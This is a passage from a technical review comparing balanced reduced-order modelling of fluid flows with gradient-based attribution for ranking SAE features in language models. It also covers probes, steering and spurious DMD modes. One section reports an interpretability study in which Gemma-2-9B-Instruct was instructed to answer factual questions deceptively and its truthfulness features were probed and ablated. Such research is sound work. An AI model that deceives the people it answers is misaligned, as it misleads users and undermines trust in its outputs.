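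A nonlinear version of CoBRAS did better on its own. Otto and colleagues replaced the inner products with a Gaussian kernel, which gives curved coordinates, and learned the equations for those coordinates by regression. With 15 coordinates, the model predicted the flow accurately even at late times. The same regression on coordinates from kernel principal component analysis, which considers only variance, gave forecasts no better than assuming no disturbance. The choice of coordinates therefore accounts for most of the difference.

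### What the ranking costs

A reduced jet model with 40 modes took half a second per trajectory on a laptop, compared with about 180 seconds for the full simulation. But to compute the gradients, Otto and colleagues solved the adjoint equations 120 times over 40 time steps, which took about as much computation as 48 extra trajectories.

Experiments rarely supply adjoint data, because a wind tunnel can't run its flow backwards. The Eigensystem Realization Algorithm is an alternative that builds a model from recorded responses to pulses. Taira and colleagues report that it gives the same reduced-order model as balanced POD without any adjoint simulation. *Reduced order models for control of fluids using the Eigensystem Realization Algorithm* (2009) applies it to fluids. But the algorithm doesn't produce the balancing and adjoint modes, so it is little help in finding which flow patterns matter.

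*Uncovering Extreme Event Mechanisms for Prediction and Control with Sensitivity-Balanced Projections* (Zolman, Mokbel and colleagues, 2026) obtains the gradients for CoBRAS by backpropagating through the simulation, which avoids deriving the adjoint equations by hand. The paper studies rare events such as bursts of energy dissipation in a turbulent flow and rogue waves in a model of the ocean. POD tends to miss the causes of these events because they are rare in the data and often start from low-energy states. To test whether the CoBRAS modes matter, Zolman and colleagues built controllers that push the system along the leading modes, and these prevented the events completely. This is stronger evidence than accurate prediction, because a mode could predict an event without causing it.

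For experiments, they propose training a neural network on the recorded data and taking gradients from the network. This makes the method usable without a simulator, but the theorem on output samples is a reason for caution, because two networks can fit the same records and still differ in their sensitive directions. The ranking will therefore depend partly on the network's design and training, and the safest check is to intervene on the real system.

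The user also has to choose an output and a time horizon. If the output in the two-variable example were the strength of the vortex, the streaks would have zero observability, because they never affect the vortex. Balanced truncation would then discard the streaks, although they hold nearly all the energy. A horizon that is too short can hide a disturbance whose effect appears later. In the three-variable system, CoBRAS worked well with a horizon of at least four sampling intervals, and extending it further made little difference.

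## Ranking SAE features by their effect on the output

Balanced methods for flows rank a direction by how much it varies and how strongly later outputs depend on it. Attribution ranks SAE features in a similar way, by multiplying each feature's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. Researchers can then test the highest-ranked features by editing them and rerunning the model.

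### The procedure

The user first chooses an output F, which must be a single number, such as the log-probability of the correct answer or the difference between the model's scores (logits) for "True" and "False". F can also be a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. But the divergence from the unedited predictions has its minimum, zero, at the unedited activations, so its gradient and every first-order score are zero there.

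The second choice is the intervention. Let zⱼ(t) be the activation of feature j at token t, dⱼ its decoder direction, and g(t) the gradient of F with respect to the layer's activation vector at that token. Raising zⱼ by 1 adds dⱼ to the vector, so the output changes at the rate dⱼᵀg(t). Each intervention has its own attribution, where E denotes an average over prompts:

| Intervention | Attribution |
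|---|---|
| Steering by ε at the last token | ε E[dⱼᵀg(last)] |
| Zero-ablation | −E[Σₜ zⱼ(t) dⱼᵀg(t)] |
| Mean-ablation, with mean z̄ⱼ | E[Σₜ (z̄ⱼ − zⱼ(t)) dⱼᵀg(t)] |
| Clamping to a value c | E[Σₜ (c − zⱼ(t)) dⱼᵀg(t)] |

Guo and colleagues give the first three formulas. The formula for clamping, the form of steering in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), can be derived in the same way. Clamping sets the feature to the same value for every prompt. If a feature has an activation of 4 at one token and the output rises by 0.05 nats per unit of activation, zeroing the feature is predicted to lower the output by 0.2 nats.

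With 200 prompts and an SAE of 16,384 features, ablating each feature on each prompt would take about 3.3 million runs of the model. Attribution takes 200 forward and 200 backward passes, plus one multiplication by the decoder matrix for each token. The user can then ablate or steer the top 50 features one at a time, which takes at most 10,000 more runs. This check matters because attribution only gives a linear estimate of each feature's effect.

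Unlike most activity scores, attribution (activation times gradient) does not depend on the length of the decoder direction, because lengthening the direction shrinks the activation and increases the gradient by the same factor. Balanced truncation has the same property. But CoBRAS, the version of balanced truncation for nonlinear flows, averages the variance and the squared sensitivity separately before combining them, whereas attribution multiplies activation and gradient on each prompt and then averages the products.

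Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on half the prompts, where the output ignores it, and 0 on the other half, where the output has a slope of 1. The root-mean-square activation times the root-mean-square slope is 0.5, but the zero-ablation attribution is 0, which is correct for these prompts. The separate averages cannot detect that the feature is active only when it has no effect. (This comparison is an inference from the formulas.)

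### What correlations leave open

Most methods for finding features use only activations and outputs recorded on ordinary prompts. They rank features by correlation, by the difference between two class averages, or by the weights of a linear probe (a regression that predicts some property from the activations). Guo and colleagues call such scores observational and prove that they do not, in general, determine the effect of an intervention.

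Suppose two prompts have activations (1, 0) and (3, 0) and outputs of 2 and 6. The functions 2x₁, 2x₁ + 100x₂ and 2x₁ − 100x₂ all fit these data exactly, so any score computed only from the recorded activations and outputs is the same for all three. But increasing x₂ by one unit through steering changes the output by 0, 100 and −100, respectively.

The general proof works the same way. Let V be the span of all differences between observed activations, and ζ any vector perpendicular to V. Let x₁ be one of the observed activations, and ū the average edit. Adding ζᵀ(x − x₁) to F leaves the output unchanged on every recorded prompt but changes the attribution by ūᵀζ. If ū is not in V, a suitable ζ can make the attribution any number. The proof assumes that nothing rules out the altered functions in advance.

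This condition nearly always holds in Guo and colleagues' experiments. They compare prompts only within groups that share a task, an answer and a length. A group in the evaluation data has at most 11 prompts, so V has at most 10 dimensions, and almost all of a typical steering edit lies outside it. Larger samples reduce the part outside V only slowly. In Gemma-2-9B, a ten-token prompt has 32,256 activation values after the first token, so even 7,000 prompts of that length could not vary in every direction. If the prompts did vary in every direction, the theorem would no longer apply, but a correlation or a probe could still give the wrong result.

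### Why a probe gets the effect wrong

A probe coefficient implies a prediction: if the output rises by β for each unit of a feature's score, an edit of one unit should change the output by β. Guo and colleagues prove that the error of this prediction splits exactly into three terms:

probe's prediction − attribution = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance

The Stein residual arises when the output is a curved function of the activation. Suppose half the prompts have an activation of 0 and an output of 0, and the other half have an activation of 10 and an output of 1, with a steep S-shaped curve between them. The regression slope is 0.1, but the curve is flat at both ends, so a small edit to the activation on any of these prompts doesn't change the output. The residual is zero if the output is linear or the activations have a Gaussian distribution.

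The omitted-variable term arises when features vary together. If two coordinates are always equal and the output depends only on the second, a probe on the first has a coefficient of 1, but steering the first has no effect. The same term also arises across tokens when a probe reads only the last token but an ablation also removes the feature from earlier tokens.

The edit–gradient covariance matters for ablation because the size of the edit differs between prompts. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on 1% of prompts and 0 on the rest, and the output has a slope of 1 only on that 1%. The average activation is 0.1 and the average slope is 0.01. Multiplying them gives an estimate that ablation lowers the output by 0.001 on average, but the true figure is 0.1. Among the features Guo and colleagues tested, this covariance was larger than the product of the averages in 17–52% of cases, depending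 on the model, and it reversed the sign in 4–26%.

### Tests on four models

Guo and colleagues tested one SAE each for GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and doing simple arithmetic. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer. They used 7,063 prompts to select candidate features with FDFI, an importance test that allows for dependence between features, and 1,755 other prompts to measure effects on the output.

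Each selected feature was zeroed on its own, and the actual change in log-probability was compared with two predictions, one from the gradient on that prompt and one from a probe. The table gives the prediction errors in standard deviations of the log-probability within a task.

| Model | Correct sign: gradient | Correct sign: probe | Mean error: gradient | Mean error: probe | Correlation with actual change: gradient | Correlation with actual change: probe |
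|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The gradient predicts the sign correctly in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%. The probe's result is worse than guessing, but it exaggerates the probe's failure. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no change whenever the feature is inactive there, which Guo and colleagues count as a wrong sign. Probes on activations averaged over all tokens mostly avoid this problem, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution in 16–54% of cases and typically implied an effect several times too large.

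For very small steering edits, attribution matched the actual response almost perfectly and beat the probe coefficient for all 380 features tested. The effects of larger edits are harder to predict. Guo and colleagues ranked the candidates in 28 combinations of model and task, and counted how often the feature with the largest steering response came first under each score. Random choice would succeed in about 3.3 of the 28.

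| Size of the steering edit | Attribution | Probe coefficient | FDFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 28 | 2 | 4 |
| The feature's maximum activation | 16 | 1 | 3 |
| Twice the maximum | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Five times the maximum | 5 | 3 | 2 |

At five times the maximum, attribution was barely better than chance, and for most features the actual response per unit differed from the prediction by more than half.

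Guo and colleagues also chose sets of up to ten features and ablated each set on new prompts. Sets chosen by attribution had a larger average effect than those chosen by correlation, rank test or probe coefficient in all 28 combinations. Part of this advantage follows from the attribution rule, which is designed to find the largest average effect on the training prompts. Attribution also had a larger effect than FDFI, a more elaborate statistical test, in 23 of the 28 combinations. But its effect was smaller on average in Gemma-2-2B, and the confidence interval for the overall difference includes zero. The evidence that attribution outperforms simple correlations is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it outperforms FDFI.

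### The "Turkish" example

Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Guo and colleagues zeroed the first-ranked of the 39 features that FDFI selects for tasks of this kind, and the probability rose only to 0.353. Zeroing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature was evidently lowering the probability of the correct answer. The first edit had the smaller effect although it was four times larger. In standardised units, the gradient predicted a change of 0.012 for the first edit and 0.224 for the second, and the actual changes were 0.015 and 0.201.

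Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results, using a rule that required attribution to do better than FDFI, so it illustrates the problem but isn't evidence of how common it is. A third prompt, about the most widely spoken language in Italy, shows a limit of attribution. The predictions for the same two features were again close in absolute terms. But when Guo and colleagues ablated ten features together, the log-probability fell by 0.142 for the FDFI set and 0.066 for the attribution set, whereas the summed attributions had predicted rises of 0.176 and 0.316.

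### The parallel with the theorem for flows

Otto and colleagues proved that records of a flow's states and outputs do not always determine its sensitive directions. Their proof and the one by Guo and colleagues both start with a function that fits the records, then change it only in directions the records do not cover. Gradients provide the missing information in both cases. This parallel is an inference from the two proofs.

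Otto and colleagues make different assumptions. They assume the map is linear and depends on a known number of directions, r, and they ask which directions those are. The answer is unique when there are as many independent samples as state variables. The effect of some edits can be determined from far fewer samples, because an edit that is a combination of recorded states changes a linear map's output by the same combination of recorded outputs.

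Guo and colleagues allow the output to be nonlinear and consider only the average first-order effect of a particular edit. If the average edit lies outside the observed span, this effect could have any value. An edit inside the span may still have an unknown effect, because the values of a curved function at a few points do not determine its slopes there. Neither theorem implies the other in general. Guo and colleagues add an arbitrary linear term, which can increase the number of sensitive directions, while Otto and colleagues hold that number fixed.

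Anyone who can run an SAE inside a language model can usually also use backpropagation to compute a feature's first-order effect on the output. They therefore have little reason to infer that effect from correlations, unlike someone who has only wind-tunnel records.

### Features that a probe reads and features the model uses

A probe for truthfulness gives a direct test of whether readable information affects behaviour. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked the 16,384 features of a layer-20 SAE once by the inner product of each feature's decoder direction with the probe's weights, and once by the average size of the gradient of the True–False logit difference.

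The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, though this is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance. Ablating 16 shared features changed the answer on 13% of statements, and ablating 54 changed it on 27%. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe changed the answer on about 6% of statements, and ablating random features changed it on 1%. But ablating the probe-only features changed the probe's reading about five times as much as ablating the shared ones did.

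When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half the data and tested them on the rest, the gap narrowed to 12.2% for shared features against 8.5% for the probe's own. A method without output gradients also did well. It selected features by their contribution to the probe's reading, taking account of how active they were, and ablating 16 of them changed 17.6% of answers. Much of the first probe ranking's weakness may therefore come from ignoring activations. The gradient ranking ignores them too. Ablation removes zⱼdⱼ, so ablating a feature with a steep gradient but almost no activation removes very little.

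### Choosing features to steer

Steering usually needs a large edit, for which a gradient can be misleading. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure the effect of a large edit directly. They first find the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction promotes most when passed straight to the model's output layer. They then amplify the feature strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find which of the 20 tokens ranks highest in the model's predictions. If that token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of size N, they compute

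P = (1 − r/N) p

The output score is P with the edit minus P without it. Computing it takes one forward pass per feature, or 16,384 passes for the smallest public Gemma SAEs.

They also compute an input score, the share of a feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear among the same 20. In Gemma-2-2B and 9B, features with high input scores are mostly in the early layers, those with high output scores are mostly in the late layers, and few features score high on both. A layer 8 feature that fires on "primary" has an input score of 0.82, but amplifying it only made the model repeat "school". Amplifying a layer 22 feature with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

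Arad and colleagues report that discarding features with low output scores improves steering two- to threefold over the published SAE results on AxBench, a steering benchmark. In their own rerun, it raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Prompting the model scored about 1.07 in the published results. The filter also removes the concepts whose features fail it, so it does not help someone who needs to steer towards one of those concepts. The output score may also miss features that change tone or reasoning without promoting particular words.

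*Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses only the decoder to predict how strong an edit needs to be. Of the two features it compares, the one with many close neighbours in the dictionary reaches a refusal threshold at a much smaller steering coefficient than the isolated one. Because a steering edit is never perfectly targeted, ranking features at one fixed coefficient partly measures how crowded each feature's neighbourhood is.

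### Do wider dictionaries contain more features that matter?

*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, by Sarkar and Deka, uses attribution to count features. They took SAEs of seven widths, from 16,384 to 1,048,576 features, for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and kept the average number of active features per token the same across widths. On 200 ordinary text passages, they counted a feature as firing if it was active on more than one token in 10,000, and as causally active if the average absolute value of its activation times gradient exceeded a threshold.

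Over this 64-fold increase in width, the number of firing features grew 15.6-fold, from 15,973 to 249,566, while the number of causally active features grew 4.35-fold, from 328 to 1,427. If this holds generally, most of the extra features in a wide SAE describe the activations in finer detail but have little effect on the output.

The starting value of 328 is not a finding. Sarkar and Deka set the threshold so that exactly the top 2% of the smallest SAE would pass, and then kept it fixed for the wider ones. They recalibrated it for Gemma-2-9B, which is why that model also has 328 causally active features at the same width. Only the growth is informative, and it depends on where they put the threshold:

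| Threshold, relative to the main one | Growth in causally active features |
|---|---|
| 0.1 times | 21.4-fold |
| 0.3 times | 12.3-fold |
| 1 times | 4.35-fold |
| 3 times | 3.1-fold |
| 10 times | 4.4-fold |

The test they set in advance required growth below tenfold at four of the five thresholds, and they report that it failed. An appendix shows growth of only 4.0- to 4.7-fold for thresholds from one quarter to four times the main one, which is hard to reconcile with the second row.

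The growth is also uneven. The count fell to 171 at a width of 65,536, then rose more than eightfold as the width increased another 16-fold. In a separate set of SAEs whose sparsity varied with width, the count reached 28,801. Sarkar and Deka attribute this to the larger number of active features per token, but the result therefore holds only at matched sparsity.

They also fitted a curve that levels off at about 1,990 causally active features. The fit uses four points, and the 95% interval for the limit runs from 0 to 4,225 by one method and from 545 to 5,130 by another. Both intervals extend past the layer's 2,304 dimensions, so the data barely constrain the limit.

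It is unclear what the scores measure, which is the most serious concern about them. Their rank correlation with exact activation patching, which replaces a feature's activation with its value on another input, was 0.84. The correlation was 0.36 with zero-ablation and 0.19 with mean-ablation, and the latter is not clearly different from zero. A ranking that works for one intervention can therefore work poorly for another. Replacing the decoder with random directions still left 225 features above the threshold, so the count depends largely on how strongly features activate and less on what their directions mean.

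Sarkar and Deka also found that the correlation between a feature's firing rate and whether it is causally active changes sign with the type of SAE. Across 20 SAEs, it was between −0.70 and −0.10 within the standard, gated and p-anneal types, but +0.74 within the TopK type. They suggest that the TopK rule links how often a feature fires to how strongly it fires, and that attribution increases with strength. Keeping only the features that fire most often would therefore work fairly well for a TopK SAE, but in the other types it would tend to discard the causally active ones.

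### Building the output into the dictionary

These methods all rank features from SAEs trained without information about the output. Two methods from 2024 use that information in the decomposition itself.

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, start from the last layer and work backwards. At each layer they compute the principal components, drop those with almost no variance and whiten the rest. Over the whole dataset, they collect the gradients of the next layer's features with respect to the whitened activations. The singular vectors of the matrix of these gradients become the new directions. Finally, they drop directions with almost no effect on the next layer and multiply each remaining direction by its singular value.

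This is very close to balancing. Let W_x be the covariance of the activations and W_g the average of ∇F∇Fᵀ, where F now stands for the next layer's features. Whitening the activations changes the second matrix to

W_x^½ W_g W_x^½

which has the same eigenvalues as W_xW_g. These are the squares of the singular values that CoBRAS uses. Apart from the choice of origin, the Local Interaction Basis therefore gives the same directions in the same order as CoBRAS would with the next layer as its output. Only the scale differs: CoBRAS gives each coordinate a variance of σ, and the Local Interaction Basis gives it σ². This equivalence is an inference from the algebra.

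In a small network trained on modular addition and another trained to classify images, the method isolated more of the features that matter for the computation than principal components did. In GPT-2 and a smaller language model, its features were no easier to interpret than principal components and still interacted densely. Bushnaq and colleagues deliberately assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions. If language models store more features than that, no set of balanced directions can separate them all, however well they predict the next layer.

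*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) keeps the large dictionary but trains the SAE to minimise the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. For the same model performance, these end-to-end SAEs needed significantly fewer active features per input, and fewer features in total, than SAEs trained to reconstruct activations.

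This loss also resembles balancing. If e is a small reconstruction error, J the matrix of derivatives of the logits and p the vector of predicted probabilities, then

KL ≈ ½ eᵀ Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J e

Training an end-to-end SAE penalises errors more in directions that affect the predictions. CoBRAS minimises an error with the same kind of weighting, but it averages the weights over all states, whereas the SAE's weights differ for each token. CoBRAS also has an exact solution from one singular value decomposition, while the SAE has to learn its dictionary by gradient descent through the rest of the model. The SAE also reconstructs the layer's activations less faithfully, because a reconstruction can produce the right predictions without resembling the original activations.

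*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) uses a related loss. It compresses each step of a model's written reasoning into a sparse code and trains that code, with an L1 penalty, to predict the step's tokens instead of reconstructing activations. Because the target is the text of one step, a feature can score well without influencing the model's final answer.

Even when an SAE is trained end to end on the model's output, its features still need to be ranked. There are thousands of them, and the loss averages over all predictions in the training text, whereas a user may care about one behaviour.

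### When the gradient misleads

A gradient describes how the output changes near the current activations, but an ablation may change them by a large amount. Suppose the output is the smaller of z and 1, and z is 3. The gradient is zero, so attribution predicts no effect, yet setting z to zero lowers the output by 1. Averaging the gradient over the path from 3 to 0 gives 1/3, and multiplying by the change in z, −3, gives the correct effect of −1. This method, called integrated gradients, needs a separate forward and backward pass for each point sampled on the path.

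Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, offer a cheaper correction. For an edit δ, they add the next term of the Taylor series:

corrected estimate = gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. A second backward pass gives the product Hδ without building H, and the whole calculation takes about three times as much computation as a single backward pass. The ratio of the second term to the first, ignoring signs, indicates how far to trust the original attribution. For example, if the output is z² and z is 2, attribution predicts that zeroing z will change the output by −8. The second term is +4, which gives the true change of −4, and the ratio of 0.5 correctly indicates a large error.

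The curvature comes mostly from the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature through the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the edited neuron's activation function, with almost no correlation between the two. Corrections that used only the neuron's curvature made the estimates worse. Zhang and Wang propose computing attributions for every component, flagging those with a high ratio and correcting only these. For large edits, they divide the path into several steps, which cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. A single correction would not help in the example with a flat output, because the second derivative is also zero there.

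Their method works for any differentiable activation, but they leave the effect of the SAE encoder's own nonlinearity to future work. This omission is not a problem for edits that add a multiple of dⱼ to the activation. Guo and colleagues point out that the encoder affects only the size of such an edit, not the gradient of the output.

Ablating the top features one at a time can still give a misleading picture of their importance. Suppose the output is the smaller of z₁ + z₂ and 1, and both activations are 1. The gradient is zero for both features, and zeroing either one changes nothing, but zeroing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Ablating a single feature can also overstate its importance, as with the GPT-2 features whose removal mainly broke a cancellation. A user who suspects either case has to ablate features in groups.

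### Prompts, outputs and rare inputs

An attribution ranking applies only to the prompts that produced it. Sarkar and Deka tested this with 56 features that earlier work had identified as responsible for matching verbs to their subjects in Pythia-70m. On prompts designed for that task, the top 5% of features by attribution included 55 of the 56. On ordinary text, the top 5% included only 4% of them.

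The choice of output matters as much. In the experiment on deceptive answers, Tiwari and colleagues ranked features by their effect on the difference between "True" and "False". Ablating 16 shared features on 800 statements changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", without making the answers more accurate. These features push the model towards saying "True", which is what the chosen output measures. A user looking for features that control honesty would have needed a different output.

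Averaging can also hide a feature's effect. A feature that raises the log-probability of the answer by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half has an average effect of zero. Taking absolute values before averaging, as Sarkar and Deka do, would keep this feature near the top of the ranking, but the score would no longer show whether an intervention raises or lowers the log-probability.

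Rare features are harder to rank. Suppose a feature fires on one token in 100,000 and changes the output by 5 nats when it does. Its average effect is 0.00005 nats per token, so it ranks below a feature that changes every prediction by 0.001 nats. Averaging only over the tokens where each feature fires would reverse the order, but this requires examples of the rare feature firing. A random sample of 100,000 tokens has about a 37% chance of containing none, in which case the feature's zero-ablation attribution is exactly zero.

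Steering attribution can score a feature even when it is inactive, because dⱼᵀg is defined on every prompt. It can therefore identify inactive features whose directions would change the output if they were activated. But it measures this sensitivity on ordinary prompts, and the model may respond differently on the rare prompts that activate the feature. If those rare cases matter, the user has to collect or write prompts that produce them and rank the features again on those prompts.

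## Removing spurious components

A decomposition can return components that the system does not have, such as the false resonance peaks in truncated flow models, and a ranking will mix them in with the real ones. Fluid dynamicists can remove many false DMD modes with a test that has a mathematical guarantee. SAE users have only indirect checks, which have shown that the usual quality scores can be almost as high for a random network or a nearly random dictionary as for a trained one.

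### Noise and too high a rank

DMD returns as many modes as its matrix has rows, because an n × n matrix always has n eigenvalues, counting repeats (Mezić, Cortés and colleagues, 2026, *Koopman operator theory*). A flow with a single oscillation needs only two eigenvalues, a complex conjugate pair. If the user keeps 15 dimensions, DMD still produces 15 modes, and the other 13 have no counterpart in the flow.

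Sensor noise makes the true rank of the snapshot matrix hard to determine, so the user has to guess how many dimensions to keep. Most users guess high, because too low a rank would lose real modes. DMD then fits part of the noise as if it were dynamics, and each resulting spurious mode has a frequency and a growth rate, just as a real mode does.

Noise also distorts the real modes. Suppose a variable has a variance of 1 and keeps 98% of its value at each step on average, and the sensor adds independent noise with a variance of 0.1. Least squares estimates the fraction kept as 0.98/1.1, or 0.89, because the noise adds to the variance in the denominator but averages out of the covariance in the numerator. This reduces the apparent half-life from 34 steps to 6.

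### Oscillations in data that do not oscillate

POD and principal component analysis can produce waves from data that contain none. Suppose each record shows one bump on a ring, equally likely to be anywhere. The covariance between points i and j then depends only on their separation, c(i − j). On a ring of n points, every such covariance has waves as its eigenvectors:

Σⱼ c(i − j) e^(2πikj/n) = ĉ(k) e^(2πiki/n)

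where ĉ(k), the variance of the wave with k cycles, is the Fourier transform of c. (The i multiplying π is the imaginary unit.) If the bump is Gaussian with a standard deviation of a tenth of the ring, a sine and a cosine with one cycle hold 74% of the variance, and a pair with two cycles holds 23%. Yet no record has more than one bump.

Smooth drift has a similar effect. For a long random walk that starts at zero, the first component is a quarter of a sine wave and accounts for 81% of the variance, while the second is three quarters of a wave and accounts for 9%. Shinn named such patterns phantom oscillations in 2023.

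These components reconstruct the data well and reappear in a new sample of bumps, so neither variance explained nor a repeat on fresh data reveals the problem. The covariance does not reveal it either, because waves with independent random phases can have the same covariance as the bumps. The user has to look at individual records to see whether anything oscillates.

### Spectral pollution

DMD can also produce false eigenvalues from perfect data. A nonlinear flow has no matrix that advances every state exactly, but it does have a Koopman operator K, which acts on functions of the state. If F takes each state x to the next, then

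(Kg)(x) = g(F(x))

The Koopman operator K is linear even if the dynamics F are not, but it acts on an infinite-dimensional space. The user therefore chooses a dictionary of N functions and approximates K with an N × N matrix. Ordinary DMD uses the entries of the snapshot as these functions. An eigenvalue λ of the matrix may be spurious, meaning that no nonzero function g satisfies Kg = λg.

Suppose a system has an endless chain of functions g₁, g₂, g₃, …, all orthogonal and of size 1, and each becomes the next after one time step. (Arnold's cat map, which stretches a square and folds it back, has such chains.) With the first N functions as the dictionary, the matrix sends each function to the next, except the last, which it sends to zero because the next function is not in the dictionary. The matrix's only eigenvalue is 0, which would mean a pattern that vanishes in one step, but in the real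 system every function keeps its size. The eigenvalue stays at 0 however large the dictionary is.

False eigenvalues that persist in this way are called spectral pollution. Herwig, Colbrook and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding spectral pollution for transfer operators using residuals*, distinguish it from spectral invisibility, in which the method misses whole regions of the true spectrum. Both occur for the chain, because its true spectrum is the unit circle and none of the matrix's eigenvalues lie on it.

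### The residual test

Colbrook, Ayton and Szőke (2022), in *Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, check each candidate against the eigenvalue equation. Let x₁, …, x_M be snapshots and y₁, …, y_M their successors. If all snapshots have equal weight, the residual of a candidate pair (λ, g) is given by

res(λ, g)² = Σₘ |g(yₘ) − λg(xₘ)|² / Σₘ |g(xₘ)|²

The user computes the eigenpairs as before, chooses a tolerance ε, and discards every pair with a residual above ε. DMD misses these errors because it fits only the part of Kg that lies in the span of the dictionary. The residual also includes the part outside that span. Computing the residual requires one extra matrix of inner products between the dictionary functions evaluated at the successors.

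In the chain example, the candidate is the last function in the dictionary, with λ = 0. After one step it would be zero if λ = 0 were a true eigenvalue, but it becomes a function of size 1. The residual is 1 for any N, so any tolerance below 1 removes the false eigenvalue.

The guarantee applies as the number of snapshots grows and the dictionary stays fixed, provided that averages over the snapshots converge. In this limit, every surviving eigenvalue satisfies

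‖(K − λ)⁻¹‖⁻¹ ≤ ε

Equivalently, perturbing K by at most ε can put λ in its spectrum. If the system is invertible and preserves the size of every function, λ is then within ε of the true spectrum, but for a non-normal system it can be much further away. In the earlier example of a vortex that feeds streaks, changing one coefficient by little more than 0.0002 made a stable system unstable. A slowly growing mode could therefore pass the test with a tolerance of 0.001, even though every true mode decays.

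The test also cannot recover parts of K's spectrum that are missing from the matrix's eigenvalues. To find them, Colbrook and colleagues take a grid of complex numbers and compute the smallest residual that any function in the dictionary can achieve at each point. As the dictionary grows and the grid becomes finer, the points with residuals below ε converge to the set of approximate eigenvalues of K to within ε.

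Overfitting can easily invalidate the residual test. If the dictionary has as many independent functions as there are snapshots, the fit is exact and every residual is zero, even for spurious modes. Colbrook and colleagues therefore build the dictionary from one set of snapshots and compute the residuals on another. The theorem also assumes that each y is exactly the successor of its x, but sensor noise violates this assumption.

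They tested the method on the cylinder wake at a Reynolds number of 100, using 500 snapshots for the dictionary and 1,000 later ones for the residuals. The computed eigenvalues can be checked for this flow because products of Koopman eigenfunctions are also eigenfunctions, so the true eigenvalues are powers of the first one, λ₁ ≈ 0.968 + 0.253i. A dictionary of 200 linear functions was accurate up to about the 35th power but also produced many false eigenvalues, which they identified from the residuals. A dictionary of 400 nonlinear functions was much more accurate for the higher powers. For the modes they compared, the residual was always at least as large as the error in the eigenvalue.

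A small residual does not guarantee an accurate flow pattern. The two dictionaries gave nearly identical patterns for modes 1 and 2 but very different patterns for mode 20. The residual measures the error in an eigenvalue and its eigenfunction, but the pattern consists of the coefficients that rebuild the velocity field from all the eigenfunctions together.

Whether an eigenvalue is spurious can also depend on which functions the user allows. Herwig and colleagues studied a system whose eigenvalues are known exactly but have eigenfunctions outside the usual space of square-integrable functions. Those eigenvalues still influenced the numerical results. The residuals indicated that they were unreliable in the usual space, although they are genuine in a larger one.

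### Scores for delay-coordinate DMD

With few sensors, ordinary DMD may have too few dimensions to separate the oscillations in a signal. Delay-coordinate DMD stacks L consecutive snapshots into one column, so D sensors give DL numbers per column. The added dimensions can produce more spurious modes as well as more true ones.

In these coordinates, a true mode with pattern φ across the sensors and eigenvalue λ has the form (φ, λφ, λ²φ, …, λᴸ⁻¹φ). With one sensor, four delays and λ = 0.5, it is proportional to (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125). Bronstein, Wiegner and colleagues (2022), in *The spatiotemporal coupling in delay-coordinates dynamic mode decomposition*, selected modes by checking whether the ratio between consecutive blocks matches λ. Harris, Benisty and Talmon (2026), in *Geometric Mode-Selection Scores for Delay-Coordinates Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, point out that these ratios become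 unstable when an entry is close to zero. They also prove that stacking pushes false modes towards the same form, so a useful test measures how closely a mode follows it.

They propose two kinds of score, and a low value suggests a true mode in both. The geometric score measures how much of a mode lies outside the subspace U that the user kept when truncating the singular value decomposition. DMD can compute each mode either inside U, with length 1, or from the full successor snapshots, which may take it outside U. If φᵉ is the second version, the squared length of the part outside is

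R = ‖φᵉ‖² − |λ|²

Noise-driven modes tend to have a larger R because they aren't confined to a few directions. The structural score is the mean squared error from fitting the pattern φ, λφ, λ²φ, … to the L blocks of the stacked mode. A version that takes less computation keeps the eigenvalue λ that DMD already found and fits only φ.

The formula for R also shows why the common rule of ranking modes by the length of φᵉ can fail. The squared length is |λ|² + R. With many delays, false eigenvalues gather near the unit circle, so |λ|² no longer separates them from weakly damped true modes. If the true modes are strongly damped, they have a smaller |λ|² and a smaller R than the false modes, so ranking by length puts the false modes first.

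Harris and colleagues tested the scores on synthetic signals with 2, 3 or 5 true modes. Their standard case had two sensors, 200 snapshots, 66 delays, 15 computed modes and noise as strong as the signal. They varied the noise, the spacing of the frequencies, the spread of the amplitudes, the damping and the number of computed modes. They measured success by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every true mode ranks above every false one.

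| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Most two-sensor tests with weak damping | Structural scores best, geometric score close behind, then the residual test, then the ratio check |
| Two sensors, strong damping | Residual test and ratio check better than the new scores |
| One sensor | Largest advantage for the structural scores over the residual test |
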